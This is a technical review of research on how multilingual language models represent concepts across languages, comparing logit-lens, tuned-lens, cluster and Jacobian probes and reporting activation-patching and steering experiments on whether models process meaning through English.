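Word lists in a fixed format are far from normal use. Wu and colleagues used ordinary text instead, and tested the sharing claim first. They ran 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs from professionally translated news through four models with seven or eight billion parameters each: Llama-2 and Llama-3, whose training data are mostly English, the mainly Chinese Baichuan-2, and the multilingual BLOOM.

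Models trained mostly on English tend to switch back to English after a complete Chinese sentence. The researchers therefore added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, to the end of each sentence, since a model rarely changes language mid-sentence. They compared the hidden states at the last token.

Translations had high cosine similarity in all four models. They were more similar than mismatched pairs were on average, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. Inequality 1 therefore holds for whole sentences and doesn't depend on one model family or on English being dominant. However, hidden states that captured only the topic would also pass this test, because two news sentences picked at random are usually about different subjects. Comparing translations with mismatched sentences on the same topic would show how much detail the shared representation contains.

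To test the anchoring claim, Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from the Chinese Wikipedia. At each cut-off point, they compared the next Chinese token with the first token of its English translation. They had to filter heavily because tokens often do not match words. In the sentence 今天是开心的一天 ("Today is a happy day"), Llama-3's tokenizer splits the word for "happy" in two and joins the end of one word to the beginning of another. Only 今天 ("today") passed the filters, which required a complete Chinese word with a suitable dictionary translation.

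In the early layers, neither word scored better than chance. From about layer 17, the English word scored well above the Chinese one, and it stayed ahead until layer 31 of 32. This extends the Llama-2 finding to a newer model and to text that wasn't written as a test. Chinese also overtook English later than in the 70B version of Llama-2, where Chinese led for the last ten of 80 layers.

A further test did without matched words. Wu and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the different language sections of a large web corpus. These counts show how strongly a token points to a language. If English and Chinese were the only candidates, a token nine times as common in English text would count as 0.9 English and 0.1 Chinese. They weighted these values by the probabilities from the logit lens and added them up, which gave a mix of languages for each layer:

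score of a language at a layer = sum over all tokens of (probability of the language given the token × lens probability of the token)

On 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, English dominated the middle layers of the English-trained models even when the text was Chinese, and Chinese dominated only the final layers. The pattern was reversed in the mainly Chinese Baichuan-2, where Chinese dominated the middle layers for English text. The 70B models showed nearly the same pattern as the small ones. This measure includes every token, so it does not depend on which words have clear translations. But it only records which language's tokens score well, not whether they have the right meaning. For Llama-3, the evidence about meaning comes from the Wikipedia prefixes.

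### Nouns and verbs, but rarely "the" and "of"

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar examined every word of text that four models generated in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. The models were Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Gemma-2-27B and Aya-23-35B, and each generated 720 sentences.

One prompt began a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, and Llama-3.1-70B continued it with the calm water of the lake, then began a sentence about the sun. For "eau", "lac" and "soleil", the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in earlier layers, but it showed no English equivalents for "du" and "le". When the model wrote in Dutch about people growing their own food, "growing" appeared in the hidden states several tokens before the Dutch verb "kweken". The hidden states can evidently contain a word's meaning in advance, so an English token shown by the lens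 may not correspond to the next word.

To count such cases, Schut and colleagues needed to recognise translations of any word in any context. For each generated word, they gave GPT-4o the English words the lens had shown and asked it to pick the closest and rate the match from 1 to 5. They counted the word as routed through English if the rating was 4 (a close synonym) or higher. Dutch "bleek" ("turned out") with "turned" on the list gets a 5, while "vaas" ("vase") with "vessel" gets a 3 and does not count. They checked 100 of the ratings by hand.

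By this count, Llama-3.1-70B routed 55 percent of its words through English, averaged over the four languages, and Mixtral-8x22B routed 68 percent. Nouns and verbs often had an English stage, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, function words such as prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did. Some of the matches may be due to chance, because only one word among a dozen or so has to be close enough. Chance matches would inflate the totals, but they are less likely to explain the difference between kinds of words.

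Homographs, words spelled the same in both languages, are a more serious problem for the count. "Water" is both Dutch and English, so if the lens shows "water" before the model writes the Dutch word, the token could be the English stage or the Dutch answer appearing early. One of the nouns in Schut and colleagues' Dutch example of English routing, "fruit", is also a homograph. They can't resolve these cases, so they show separately how much of each result homographs could explain.

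Homographs cannot be the main reason for the effect, because it also appears in Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English. The share of Mandarin words with an English stage ranged from 41 percent in the multilingual Aya-23-35B to 71 percent in Gemma-2-27B. Wendler and colleagues had already excluded homographs by discarding words that begin like their English translations.

It is less clear why function words mostly skip the English stage. They may be easier to predict. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked the layer at which a model's final output word first becomes the top token under the lens. For words like "the", this happened around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. If the timing is similar in other languages, a French article would often become Llama-3's top token long before layer 17, where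 English took the lead in the Wikipedia test. Some function words also have no single English counterpart, such as French "du", which combines "of" and "the".

Another possibility is that models handle these words separately in each language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* offers some evidence for this, using a method that breaks a model's computation into features and follows their effects on the output. To predict the preposition after "It was a piece", the models relied on groups of features specific to one language. For the content word at the end of "I prefer drinking tea to drinking", they used groups in the middle layers that were common to all five languages in the study. Some grammar may still be shared across languages, since Schut and colleagues cite work by Brinkmann and others that found shared representations of grammatical concepts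 in two smaller models.

### An English space or a concept space

Schut and colleagues conclude that models make the important decisions about meaning in a space centred on English and process function words in the language of the text. They present this as a challenge to the view, which they attribute to Wendler and colleagues, that the concept space is not specific to any language. However, both groups got much the same results with the logit lens.

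Part of the difference is in the tasks. Each of Wendler and colleagues' prompts has one correct one-word answer, nearly always a noun, while an open-ended sentence has many possible continuations and can contain any kind of word. Schut and colleagues also suggest that a model may encode a concept in several ways and not use all of them when it writes, in which case the two studies could have observed different representations.

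Their main argument for an English-centred space comes from steering, in which they add a direction for a topic to the hidden states and see whether the model writes about that topic. Directions computed from English sentences worked better than directions computed from sentences in the language of the text. They argue that if the space were universal, directions from every language should work equally well.

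This is a good argument against a perfectly neutral space, but Wendler and colleagues did not propose one. They wrote of "concepts that are biased toward English", and in their globe English words are closer to the concept than other words. English material might well be the best source of steering directions in such a space too. Schut and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a universal space must represent English "cat" and Dutch "kat" identically. Much of the dispute is therefore about wording, namely how far a space can lean toward English and still be called a concept space. The rest is about what else the hidden state contains. Token energy is relevant to that question, but a count of English words under the lens is not.

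More recent work has tried to separate the lean toward English from the content. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching on Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for passages that a model translates well in one language direction and badly in another, then copied the hidden state at the last token of the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied in the state from a good run on a different passage. An effect that appears with both states can't come from the content of the passage.

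In Gemma, which has 34 layers, the first effect appeared at layers 15 and 16. If the good run, the donor, had been a translation into English, the bad run switched to English too. The output was equally good whether the donor came from the same passage or another. From layer 17, it mattered which passage the donor came from. This was clearest on a four-option reading test, where a donor from the same question raised accuracy from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17. With a donor from another question, accuracy stayed at 26 percent, about what guessing would give. Closely related target languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian, separated only around layer 24. The effects appeared in the same order in the other two models, although in Llama they emerged gradually and overlapped.

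| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer interpret this as a default to English that appears before the content and later gives way to the target language. If so, the lean toward English is at least partly separate from the individual concepts, like the language entry in the toy model. That would be evidence against literal translation, in which the English word's language and content would arrive together. But the donor runs in which the switch occurred had English as their target language, so the copied state may have carried the instruction to write English rather than a default that every run passes through. Their patches also changed only the last token, and the model could hold the same information at other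 positions in earlier layers.

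## Whether different probes find the same latent language

The evidence for an English stage in the middle layers comes mostly from the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues tested whether other probes assign the same language to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The models range from GPT-2 and Llama-2, which were trained mostly on English text, to the highly multilingual Apertus-8B. Most have seven to nine billion parameters.

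### Nearby words and nearby states

Decoding-based probes turn a hidden state into words and identify the language of those words. The logit lens is one of them. Another is the tuned lens, the method that *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* introduced because the logit lens fails on some models. Before applying the unembedding, it corrects the hidden state with a matrix *A* and a vector *b*:

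corrected state = *A* × hidden state + *b*

Researchers fit a separate *A* and *b* for each layer on a large amount of text, so that the corrected state comes as close as possible to the model's final one. On a test passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the logit lens did not.

Cluster-based probes do not use the vocabulary at all. Researchers run texts in each language through the model, collect the hidden states at one layer, and summarise each language's states as a Gaussian distribution, a cloud with a centre and a spread. Together the clouds form a Gaussian mixture model. The probe then calculates how likely each cloud is to produce a new hidden state:

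probability of a language = density of its cloud at the hidden state ÷ sum of the densities of all clouds

The toy model with "flower" and "花" shows how the probes can disagree. Suppose it is completing a Chinese sentence, and its middle-layer state is again (3, −1, 5). The third entry records the language of the input and has no effect on the token scores. In this layer, states from English texts are centred on (2, −1, 1) and states from Chinese texts on (2, −1, 5), both with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction.

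If we leave out "the", the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of 0.88. The cluster probe uses the squared distance from the state to each centre, which is 1 + 0 + 16 = 17 for English and 1 for Chinese. The density of each cloud is proportional to *e* raised to the power of minus the squared distance divided by 8 (twice the squared standard deviation), which gives 0.12 for English and 0.88 for Chinese.

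The tuned lens can learn that a large third entry at this layer leads to a Chinese word in the output. Its correction might add 0.5 to the first entry, add half of the third entry to the second, and set the third to zero. The result, (3.5, 1.5, 0), is the late-layer state from the earlier example, in which "花" scores highest.

| Probe | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.88 | 0.12 |
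| Tuned lens | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Cluster probe | 0.12 | 0.88 |

All three results are correct. The nearest word is English, the state resembles those that Chinese text produces, and the model is going to output Chinese. The results conflict only when researchers call each one the model's latent language.

### The same hidden states under three probes

Bayazit and colleagues began with word tasks like those of Wendler and colleagues, where the answer in each language is known in advance. They ranked models by accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of exam-style questions in many languages, because developers rarely publish the full mix of their training data. Llama-2-7B scored 27.7 percent, Aya-23-8B 40.1 percent and Apertus-8B 53.1 percent.

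When Llama-2 translated between two languages other than English, the logit lens often showed a relatively high probability for the English word. This probability was lower in Aya-23 and lower still in Apertus, where the target language also became dominant earlier. But unlike Wendler and colleagues, Bayazit and colleagues kept words that start with the same token in English and the target language. Such a token counts for both languages, which makes their relative probabilities harder to interpret.

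For ordinary text, they used 882 INCLUDE questions in ten languages other than English and examined the hidden states around the middle of each question. For the decoding probes, they generated short continuations from these states and used a program to identify the language of each continuation. For the cluster probe, they had fitted one cloud per language, using at most 100 other texts per language.

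The raw logit lens gave English more probability than the tuned lens or the cluster probe, which both favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the cluster probe was especially large 50 to 75 percent of the way through the layers, where Wendler and colleagues had found English in Llama-2. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the logit lens still gave English a large share while the cluster probe already favoured the language of the question. In Apertus, both probes gave English little probability.

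The cluster probe did not always indicate the language of the question, either. When it didn't, the language it indicated was almost never English in Apertus, but sometimes was in Llama-2. In Aya-23, the probe detected a marked but temporary shift toward English partway through the layers. So, at least in that model, a probe that does not use the unembedding can still detect an English stage.

The cluster probe also provides some evidence about sharing. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, its confidence in any one language fell sharply near the first layers and recovered later. In Apertus, it stayed low until the late layers. A shared space would make hidden states hard to assign to one language, but so could a poorly fitting cloud. Only OLMo-2-7B kept languages in clearly separate regions through nearly all its layers. This does not rule out sharing, because Inequality 1 can hold between separate clusters.

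Changing the subject of the questions made little difference to these patterns. Adding more candidate languages lowered the probability of the leading one, as expected, but the curves across layers kept much the same shape.

### Pretraining and instruction tuning

If the disagreement came from incomplete training, it should shrink as a model learns. Bayazit and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, whose developers released copies saved at different points in pretraining. They compared ten copies of each model, saved after between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens, on sentences in 21 languages.

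In OLMo-2, the cluster probe assigned states to a language with high confidence from the earliest checkpoint, while the decoding probe took the first 20 to 30 percent of training to settle. Bayazit and colleagues also counted confident pivots, cases in which a probe assigns a probability of at least 0.6 to a language other than the text's. These were rare under the cluster probe but moderately common under the decoding probe, where they slowly increased. They think that OLMo-2 learns early to keep its languages apart, while its path to the output retains a bias toward English.

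Apertus changed more abruptly. The results of both probes shifted between roughly 20 and 40 percent of training, after which the leading language in the late layers had a probability of about 0.9. But the probes seldom had the same leading language at any point in training, and they agreed even less in Apertus than in OLMo-2.

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, had much less effect. Bayazit and colleagues had expected it to increase the share of English, because instruction data often cover fewer languages than pretraining data. But the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models differed only modestly, with no systematic shift toward English. The English stage is therefore unlikely to come mainly from instruction tuning.

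### What each probe favours

Two of the three probes count against English, but each has a bias that could produce its result. The cluster probe learns from hidden states labelled with the input language, so any lasting trace of that language, such as its script, favours the input language. The tuned lens favours the output language because it learns to predict the model's final state, which usually leads to a word in that language. When a question is written entirely in Turkish, the input and output languages are the same, so both biases favour Turkish. A translation task separates the two languages, but Bayazit and colleagues combined the source and target languages into one category when they summarised those results.

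The details of a cluster probe also matter. Bayazit and colleagues first reduced the hidden states to the directions that account for 98 percent of their variance, and their clouds don't account for how these directions vary together. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) includes this joint variation in its clouds and counts the tokens for which another language fits better than the true one. It also reports failures caused by anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to concentrate in a few directions.

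The logit lens has the opposite problem, in that it misses whatever is orthogonal to the vocabulary. A state with a lot of information about Turkish could therefore still decode to English. The method also requires telling languages apart by their tokens. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) could not separate Japanese from Chinese this way, because the two share many characters, and reported only English against everything else.

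Qian and Scherrer applied the logit lens to the prompts from their patching experiments. When Gemma-3-4B translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, Latin-script tokens had about half the probability in the first 15 layers, before the patches had any effect. That share may reflect the makeup of the vocabulary more than the model's processing of the prompt. The probability of English function words then rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. The rise began where the patches had started to switch the output to English, so the decoding probe and the intervention gave consistent timing. But the source text was English, so some of these words could have come from the input rather than from a general default to English.

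### Anthropic's Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a decoding probe that avoids training on the model's predictions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it for Anthropic's Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. Here it relates a middle-layer state at one position to the final states at that position and all later ones:

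*J* = average of (change in final state ÷ small change in middle-layer state)

The researchers averaged over positions in 1,000 texts. They then multiplied a hidden state by *J* and applied the unembedding as usual. This gives the words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts. If *J* left every vector unchanged, the method would be the same as the logit lens.

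On a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside the Chinese answer 大. On a prompt of this kind, the logit lens also showed an English stage, but the tuned lens mostly showed the upcoming output, with "big" only at lower ranks in some layers. This is direct evidence that the tuned lens can miss an English stage that other lenses reveal. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector *b*, which is the same for every input.

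They also replaced the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" while the model was running, and the Chinese answer changed from 大 to 长 ("long"). This shows that the English directions affected the output, which the logit lens and cluster probes cannot establish because they only read states. But this is one prompt, and the result does not show that the model translates an English word. If "big" and 大 share a concept, the direction for "big" probably includes part of that concept, so replacing it would also change the Chinese answer.

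Some of the features they examined seem less tied to English. One responds to a direction that the Jacobian lens decodes as words for water in several languages, including English, along with common French words. This feature promotes the beginning of the French word "eau".

In another experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the model's internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. This suggests that when a lens shows the word "Spanish", it is reading a representation the model can use to report and reason about the language, which may not be what keeps its writing in Spanish.

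The Jacobian lens assigns directions only to single tokens, and the few directions active at a time account for no more than 10 percent of the variance in the hidden states. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow consistently as they pass through the model. Because the lens averages over contexts, it could largely miss a language signal that works differently from one context to the next.

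### The anchoring claim after the comparison

The disagreement between probes mainly weakens the broader form of the anchoring claim. A cluster probe undermines the inference from "the nearest words are English" to "the model is working in English", because the same state can also carry a clear mark of Turkish or Chinese. It cannot refute Inequality 2, because it does not compare hidden states with words. Bayazit and colleagues cannot say which probe best reflects the model's computation.

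The findings of Bayazit and colleagues have less bearing on the sharing claim, because Inequality 1 does not require anyone to identify the language of a hidden state. They have little bearing on the use claim, because Bayazit and colleagues only read hidden states and did not change them.

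## Intervening across languages: patching concepts and steering text

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "big" with "long" inside Claude, the Chinese answer changed accordingly, but they tried only one prompt. Other researchers have used hundreds of prompts and many models to test whether models use the shared space. Some use activation patching, and others add a steering vector to the hidden states.

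### Copying a hidden state into another prompt

Activation patching requires two runs of the same model. In the source run, researchers save the hidden state at one position after one layer. In the target run, on a different prompt, they overwrite the hidden state at the corresponding position and layer with the saved one, then let the remaining layers run. If the answer now matches the source prompt in some respect, the copied state contained that information and the later layers used it. Repeating this at every layer shows at which layer the information reached that position.

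Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this in Llama-2-7B with the translation prompts from Wendler and colleagues' earlier study. Each prompt contains five words with their translations and a sixth word to translate. In their main example, the sixth word in the source prompt is German for "book", to be translated into Italian, and the sixth word in the target prompt is French for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese.

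They copied the hidden state at the last token, the quotation mark that opens the answer. The concept and the output language can each come from either prompt, so the patched run has four possible answers: lemon in Chinese (柠檬), lemon in Italian ("limone"), book in Italian ("libro") and book in Chinese (书). For each answer, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a suitable word, including synonyms from a multilingual dictionary. They left out word pairs where two of the answers could begin with the same token. The table shows the pattern over 200 prompt pairs, with Llama-2-7B's 32 layers numbered from 0 to 31.

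| Layer of the copied state | Typical answer | Concept comes from | Output language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12–16 | limone | target prompt | source prompt |
| from 16 on | libro | source prompt | source prompt |

Copying the state at layers 0 to 11 makes no difference. To find out why, Dumas and colleagues copied states from nonsense prompts, which paired random words in random languages and had no correct answer. The target run still translated "lemon" correctly when they did this at the same layers. In these layers, the state at the quotation mark apparently contains little information beyond the fact that an answer belongs there.

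From layer 12, the copied state includes the instruction to write Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The target run therefore translates its own French word for "lemon" into Italian, although all its examples are translations into Chinese. At around layer 16, the copied state also includes the concept of a book, and the patched run gives the source prompt's answer.

The "limone" stage was shorter or weaker in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, which suggests that language and concept emerge at closer layers in those models. In Qian and Scherrer's later patches on Llama-3.1-8B, the switch to English came just one layer before the content, which is consistent with this.

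### Averaging a concept over five languages

Two explanations fit the table. One is that concept and language are independent parts of the hidden state, and the last layers express the concept in the language the prompt requires. The other is that the two are entangled. The model would then represent the concept of a book only together with a word in a particular language, such as the German "Buch", and would need a separate mapping from German words to Italian ones. With ten languages, the first explanation requires ten ways of putting a concept into words, while the second requires 90 mappings, one for each ordered pair of languages.

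Dumas and colleagues first looked for a patch that would change the concept but not the output language. They copied the state at the last token of the word to be translated instead of the state at the quotation mark. The concept passes from that token to the quotation mark over several layers, so they overwrote the token's state at the chosen layer and every later one. The model then answered 书, "book" in Chinese, with high probability, as long as the patch began no later than layer 15. After that layer, the quotation mark's state already contained the original concept, lemon.

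Together with the "limone" result, this result shows that researchers can change either the concept or the language while keeping the other. But it does not distinguish between the two explanations, because a model with entangled states could also map German "Buch" to Chinese 书.

For the deciding test, the researchers wrote five source prompts for the same concept, each with a different input language (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian) and a different output language. They averaged the five hidden states and inserted the result into the French-to-Chinese run.

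A small example shows why this distinguishes the explanations. Suppose the first two entries of a vector encode the concept and the third encodes the language. If the German state for "book" is (3, 1, 1) and the Russian one is (3, 1, −1), their average is (3, 1, 0), which preserves the concept and cancels out the language. If concept and language are entangled, the states might instead be (3, 0, 0) for German and (0, 3, 0) for Russian. Their average is then (1.5, 1.5, 0), which may not represent the meaning of either word.

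In Llama-2-7B, the averaged state gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than a state from a single language did. The same happened in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and the deliberately multilingual Aya-23-8B. Averaging alone does not explain the gain, because the probability did not rise when the researchers averaged five states for the same German word, each from a German-to-Italian prompt with different examples. They compare the effect of mixing languages to a majority vote. A word in one language may lead the model to a slightly wrong concept, for instance because the word is ambiguous, and the states from the other languages then correct the error.

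This is good evidence for both the sharing claim and the use claim, since the model computed its answer from a state that belonged to no single language. It is not evidence for or against the anchoring claim, because if all five states leaned toward English by the same amount, their average would too.

The test also can't rule out every form of entanglement. The two language entries in the example cancel exactly, but five real languages would leave some residue, which may be too small to change the answer. Averaging is also less destructive than the example suggests if later layers add up evidence from several directions. A layer that detects "book" by summing the first two entries would get 3 from (3, 0, 0), 3 from (0, 3, 0) and 3 from their average. Each language could then keep its own direction for a concept, and the model would combine these directions only when it reads them. The result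 is therefore stronger evidence against separate mappings for each pair of languages than against separate directions.

The concepts were also simple, taken from a list of 200 basic English words for things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues note that more complex concepts might behave differently, and that they did not study concepts specific to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature in the woods.

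In a last experiment, the model had to write more than one word. The prompt listed words with their definitions but left the last word undefined. The researchers replaced that word's hidden states with averaged states for another concept and had the model write the definition. They then used a separate language model to measure how similar this definition was to dictionary definitions of the inserted concept.

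The definitions scored about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when given the word normally. Averages over several languages did slightly better than states from one language. States from translation prompts and definition prompts gave similar results, so the representation isn't specific to the translation format. However, a vague definition of the right object could also score well on this measure, so the scores don't show how much detail the averaged state preserved.

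Schut and colleagues, in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, mixed hidden states for facts instead of words. They asked the model for a country's capital in two languages, such as English and Dutch, and combined the hidden states in varying proportions. Accuracy stayed roughly between the model's accuracies in the two languages, which suggests that the languages share a representation of the fact. But the mixed states led to answers in English more often than in the other language.

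### Factual recall and the order of language and content

The order Dumas and colleagues found does not apply to every task. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, patched factual prompts, which name a subject (France) and a relation (the capital of) and require the model to supply the object (Paris). They used only prompts that the model already answered correctly, and copied states only from English prompts. Two of their models, XGLM-7.5B and EuroLLM-9B, have the same general design as Llama. The third, mT5, has a separate encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer.

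One experiment used pairs of prompts with the same subject but different relations and languages. For example, the last token's state from "France's capital is" is copied into a Spanish prompt that asks for the official language of France. Without the patch, the model answers "francés". When the state came from the middle layers, XGLM and EuroLLM frequently gave the equivalent of "París", in the Spanish spelling. The relation came from the English prompt, but the output language was still Spanish.

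A further experiment makes it unlikely that the model produced "París" because the copied state already contained the answer and lacked only the language. This experiment kept the relation the same but changed the subject, for example by copying the state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about the capital of Germany. When the state was copied at somewhat later layers, the model often named the German capital in English. By then, the copied state specified both the relation and the language of the answer, but the model still looked up the answer for the subject in the Spanish prompt. It seldom named the French capital in Spanish, which would be expected if the state had contained the answer before it specified the language.

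For facts, then, the relation comes first, followed by the language and then the object. Both research groups describe this as the reverse of translation, where the language came before the concept. The two results conflict less than this suggests, because the relation is part of the instruction, whereas the concept in a translation prompt is what the model has to translate. If we compare the concept with the object instead, the language comes first in both tasks.

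Fierro and colleagues interpret the state at the last token as a function vector, which encodes an operation such as "name the capital, in English". The later layers apply this operation to the subject in the prompt. On this interpretation, translating into Italian is also an operation, so the model selects it before computing the word to output.

The staged order also depends on the model's design. In mT5, the relation and the language reached the last token at about the same layers, and mixed answers were rare. Fierro and colleagues suggest that this is because mT5's decoder can read the encoder's output at every layer, so the decoder does not need to collect the relation and the language at different times.

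The experiments support the view that languages share part of the process. The relation that the model formed from an English prompt also worked on subjects in other languages. In some languages, it made the correct answer more probable than the relation from a prompt in that language did. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) provides similar evidence. When its prompts included five solved examples in a language other than English, the model passed on the relation and extracted the answer more reliably, at rates closer to those for English. The model may therefore make some errors in other languages because it fails to start a shared procedure, rather than because it lacks the knowledge.

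The final step of retrieving the object seems to vary more between languages. A transformer layer has an attention part, which gathers information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the feed-forward parts did much of the retrieval in most languages, while attention dominated in English.

### Steering with English words

*Activation Addition* describes how to compute a steering vector from a pair of contrasting prompts. With a vector for love, for instance, the model continued "I hate you because" with a compliment and a wish to stay together forever.

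Wu and colleagues used this method to change the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text. They ran the English words "Good" and "Bad" through the model, took the difference between the two hidden states at layer 17, multiplied it by 5 and added it to the same layer at the beginning of the text. For comparison, they did the same with the Spanish words "Bueno" and "Malo" and the Chinese words 好 and 坏. Each model continued 1,000 texts per language, in ten runs with different random choices. An instruction in Spanish or Chinese kept the models from switching to English, and a separate classifier rated the sentiment of the continuations.

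They could have subtracted the unembeddings of the two words instead, as they did in several of their experiments on other data types. But the difference between the unembeddings of "Good" and "Bad" may resemble the difference between those of "Bueno" and "Malo" because vocabularies of different languages tend to have similar structures. Steering could then succeed even without a shared space in the middle layers. Using the difference between hidden states tests for that space more directly.

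The table shows the average sentiment, with higher values for more positive text.

| Model and text | No steering | Negative, text's language | Negative, English | Positive, text's language | Positive, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Spanish | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Llama-3, Chinese | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.179 |
| Llama-2, Spanish | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.149 |
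| Llama-2, Chinese | 0.223 | 0.117 | 0.156 | 0.359 | 0.227 |

The English vector moved sentiment in the intended direction all eight times, and the vector from the text's own language did so seven times. Wu and colleagues conclude that steering with an English vector works about as well as steering with one from the text's own language.

Most of the changes are small, though. In Llama-3, the English vector changed the average by between 0.001 and 0.017, while the unsteered runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.022 in Spanish and 0.030 in Chinese. The English vector's clearest success was making Spanish text more negative in Llama-2, where the Spanish vector had almost no effect. The largest change, from 0.223 to 0.359, came with the Chinese vector. But the text's average perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts it, also rose from about 15 to 546, so some of the output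 must have been badly garbled.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that steering with English affects text in other languages, especially since Wu and colleagues also used English words to steer arithmetic, code, images and sound. The effects are too small to show reliably whether English or the text's own language works better, so the experiment is only weak evidence that they work equally well.

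Schut and colleagues found the advantage for English in topic steering in all four of their models. Their dataset has 72 target words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics", with ten sentences and ten open-ended prompts for each word in each of five languages. Native speakers reviewed the material. The researchers computed a topic vector from the sentences and used a second vector to keep the output in the desired language. They counted steering as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and was free of stuttering and incoherence.

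If the space is neutral, English and Spanish should do equally well, whereas an advantage for English fits both a space built around English and a concept space that merely leans toward it. Differences in design could explain the two groups' different results. Wu and colleagues measured the general tone of a text, which many different words can produce, while Schut and colleagues required one particular word to appear. If English mainly affects the choice of nouns and verbs, as Schut and colleagues' logit lens results suggest, their test should be more sensitive to its influence. They also used much larger models than the Llama models that Wu and colleagues steered.

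Tokenization may have given English an advantage unrelated to the concept space. A word's vector may be less precise when the model has to assemble the word from several tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, the target words averaged 1.39 tokens in English, 1.80 in Mandarin and between 2.03 and 2.12 in French, German and Dutch. In Mixtral-8x22B, they averaged 1.31 tokens in English and 3.52 in Mandarin.

English vectors may also be less noisy because the models have seen more English. Researchers could check this by adapting Dumas and colleagues' averaging experiment: they would average topic vectors from several languages other than English and compare the result with the English vector. If the average did as well, the English advantage would be mostly due to noise. The case for an English-centred space would be stronger if English still did better.

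Schut and colleagues' vectors for the same topic in different languages had relatively high cosine similarity, particularly in the early middle layers, but were not identical. Part of the difference was due to language, and shifting the vectors with a language vector made them more similar. This is consistent with a hidden state being the sum of a concept part and a language part.

### Adding and removing "not"

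Negation is a harder case for a shared space than content words like "good", "bad" and "animal", because languages express it with small grammatical words in different positions. English puts "not" after the auxiliary verb, French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, and Vietnamese puts "không" before it. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether one direction controls negation across languages.

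They generated pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and the same sentence with "not". For each language, they subtracted the hidden states of the affirmative sentences from those of the negative ones and averaged the result over 150 pairs:

negation direction = average of (state in negative sentence − state in affirmative sentence)

They then had six models from the Gemma 3, Qwen and Llama 3.1 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, translate new sentences. They added or subtracted a multiple of this direction at one layer while the model processed the source sentence. An intervention counted as successful only if it reversed the negation, left the other content intact and produced readable text in the requested language. In a check on one model, human judges agreed with the automatic scoring in 96.5 percent of cases.

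The English direction worked in all four languages. Depending on the model and language, it added negation in 48 to 100 percent of sentences and removed it in 77 to 99 percent. Random directions typically had no effect. Directions from the other languages also transferred. The success rate, averaged over language pairs, was at least 79.7 percent in every model for both adding and removing negation.

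There were weak spots, mostly with the French direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removed negation from only 43 percent of English sentences and 49 percent of Chinese ones. The directions from different languages had cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82, so they overlap substantially without being the same. (For the Gemma models, the researchers first removed a few dimensions with extremely large values, which distort the comparison.)

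In the three models tested, the English direction also succeeded at least 85 percent of the time on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to find or tune it. On longer, more natural sentences it remained reliable in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, but in Llama-3.1-8B it added negation to only 58 percent of Vietnamese sentences.

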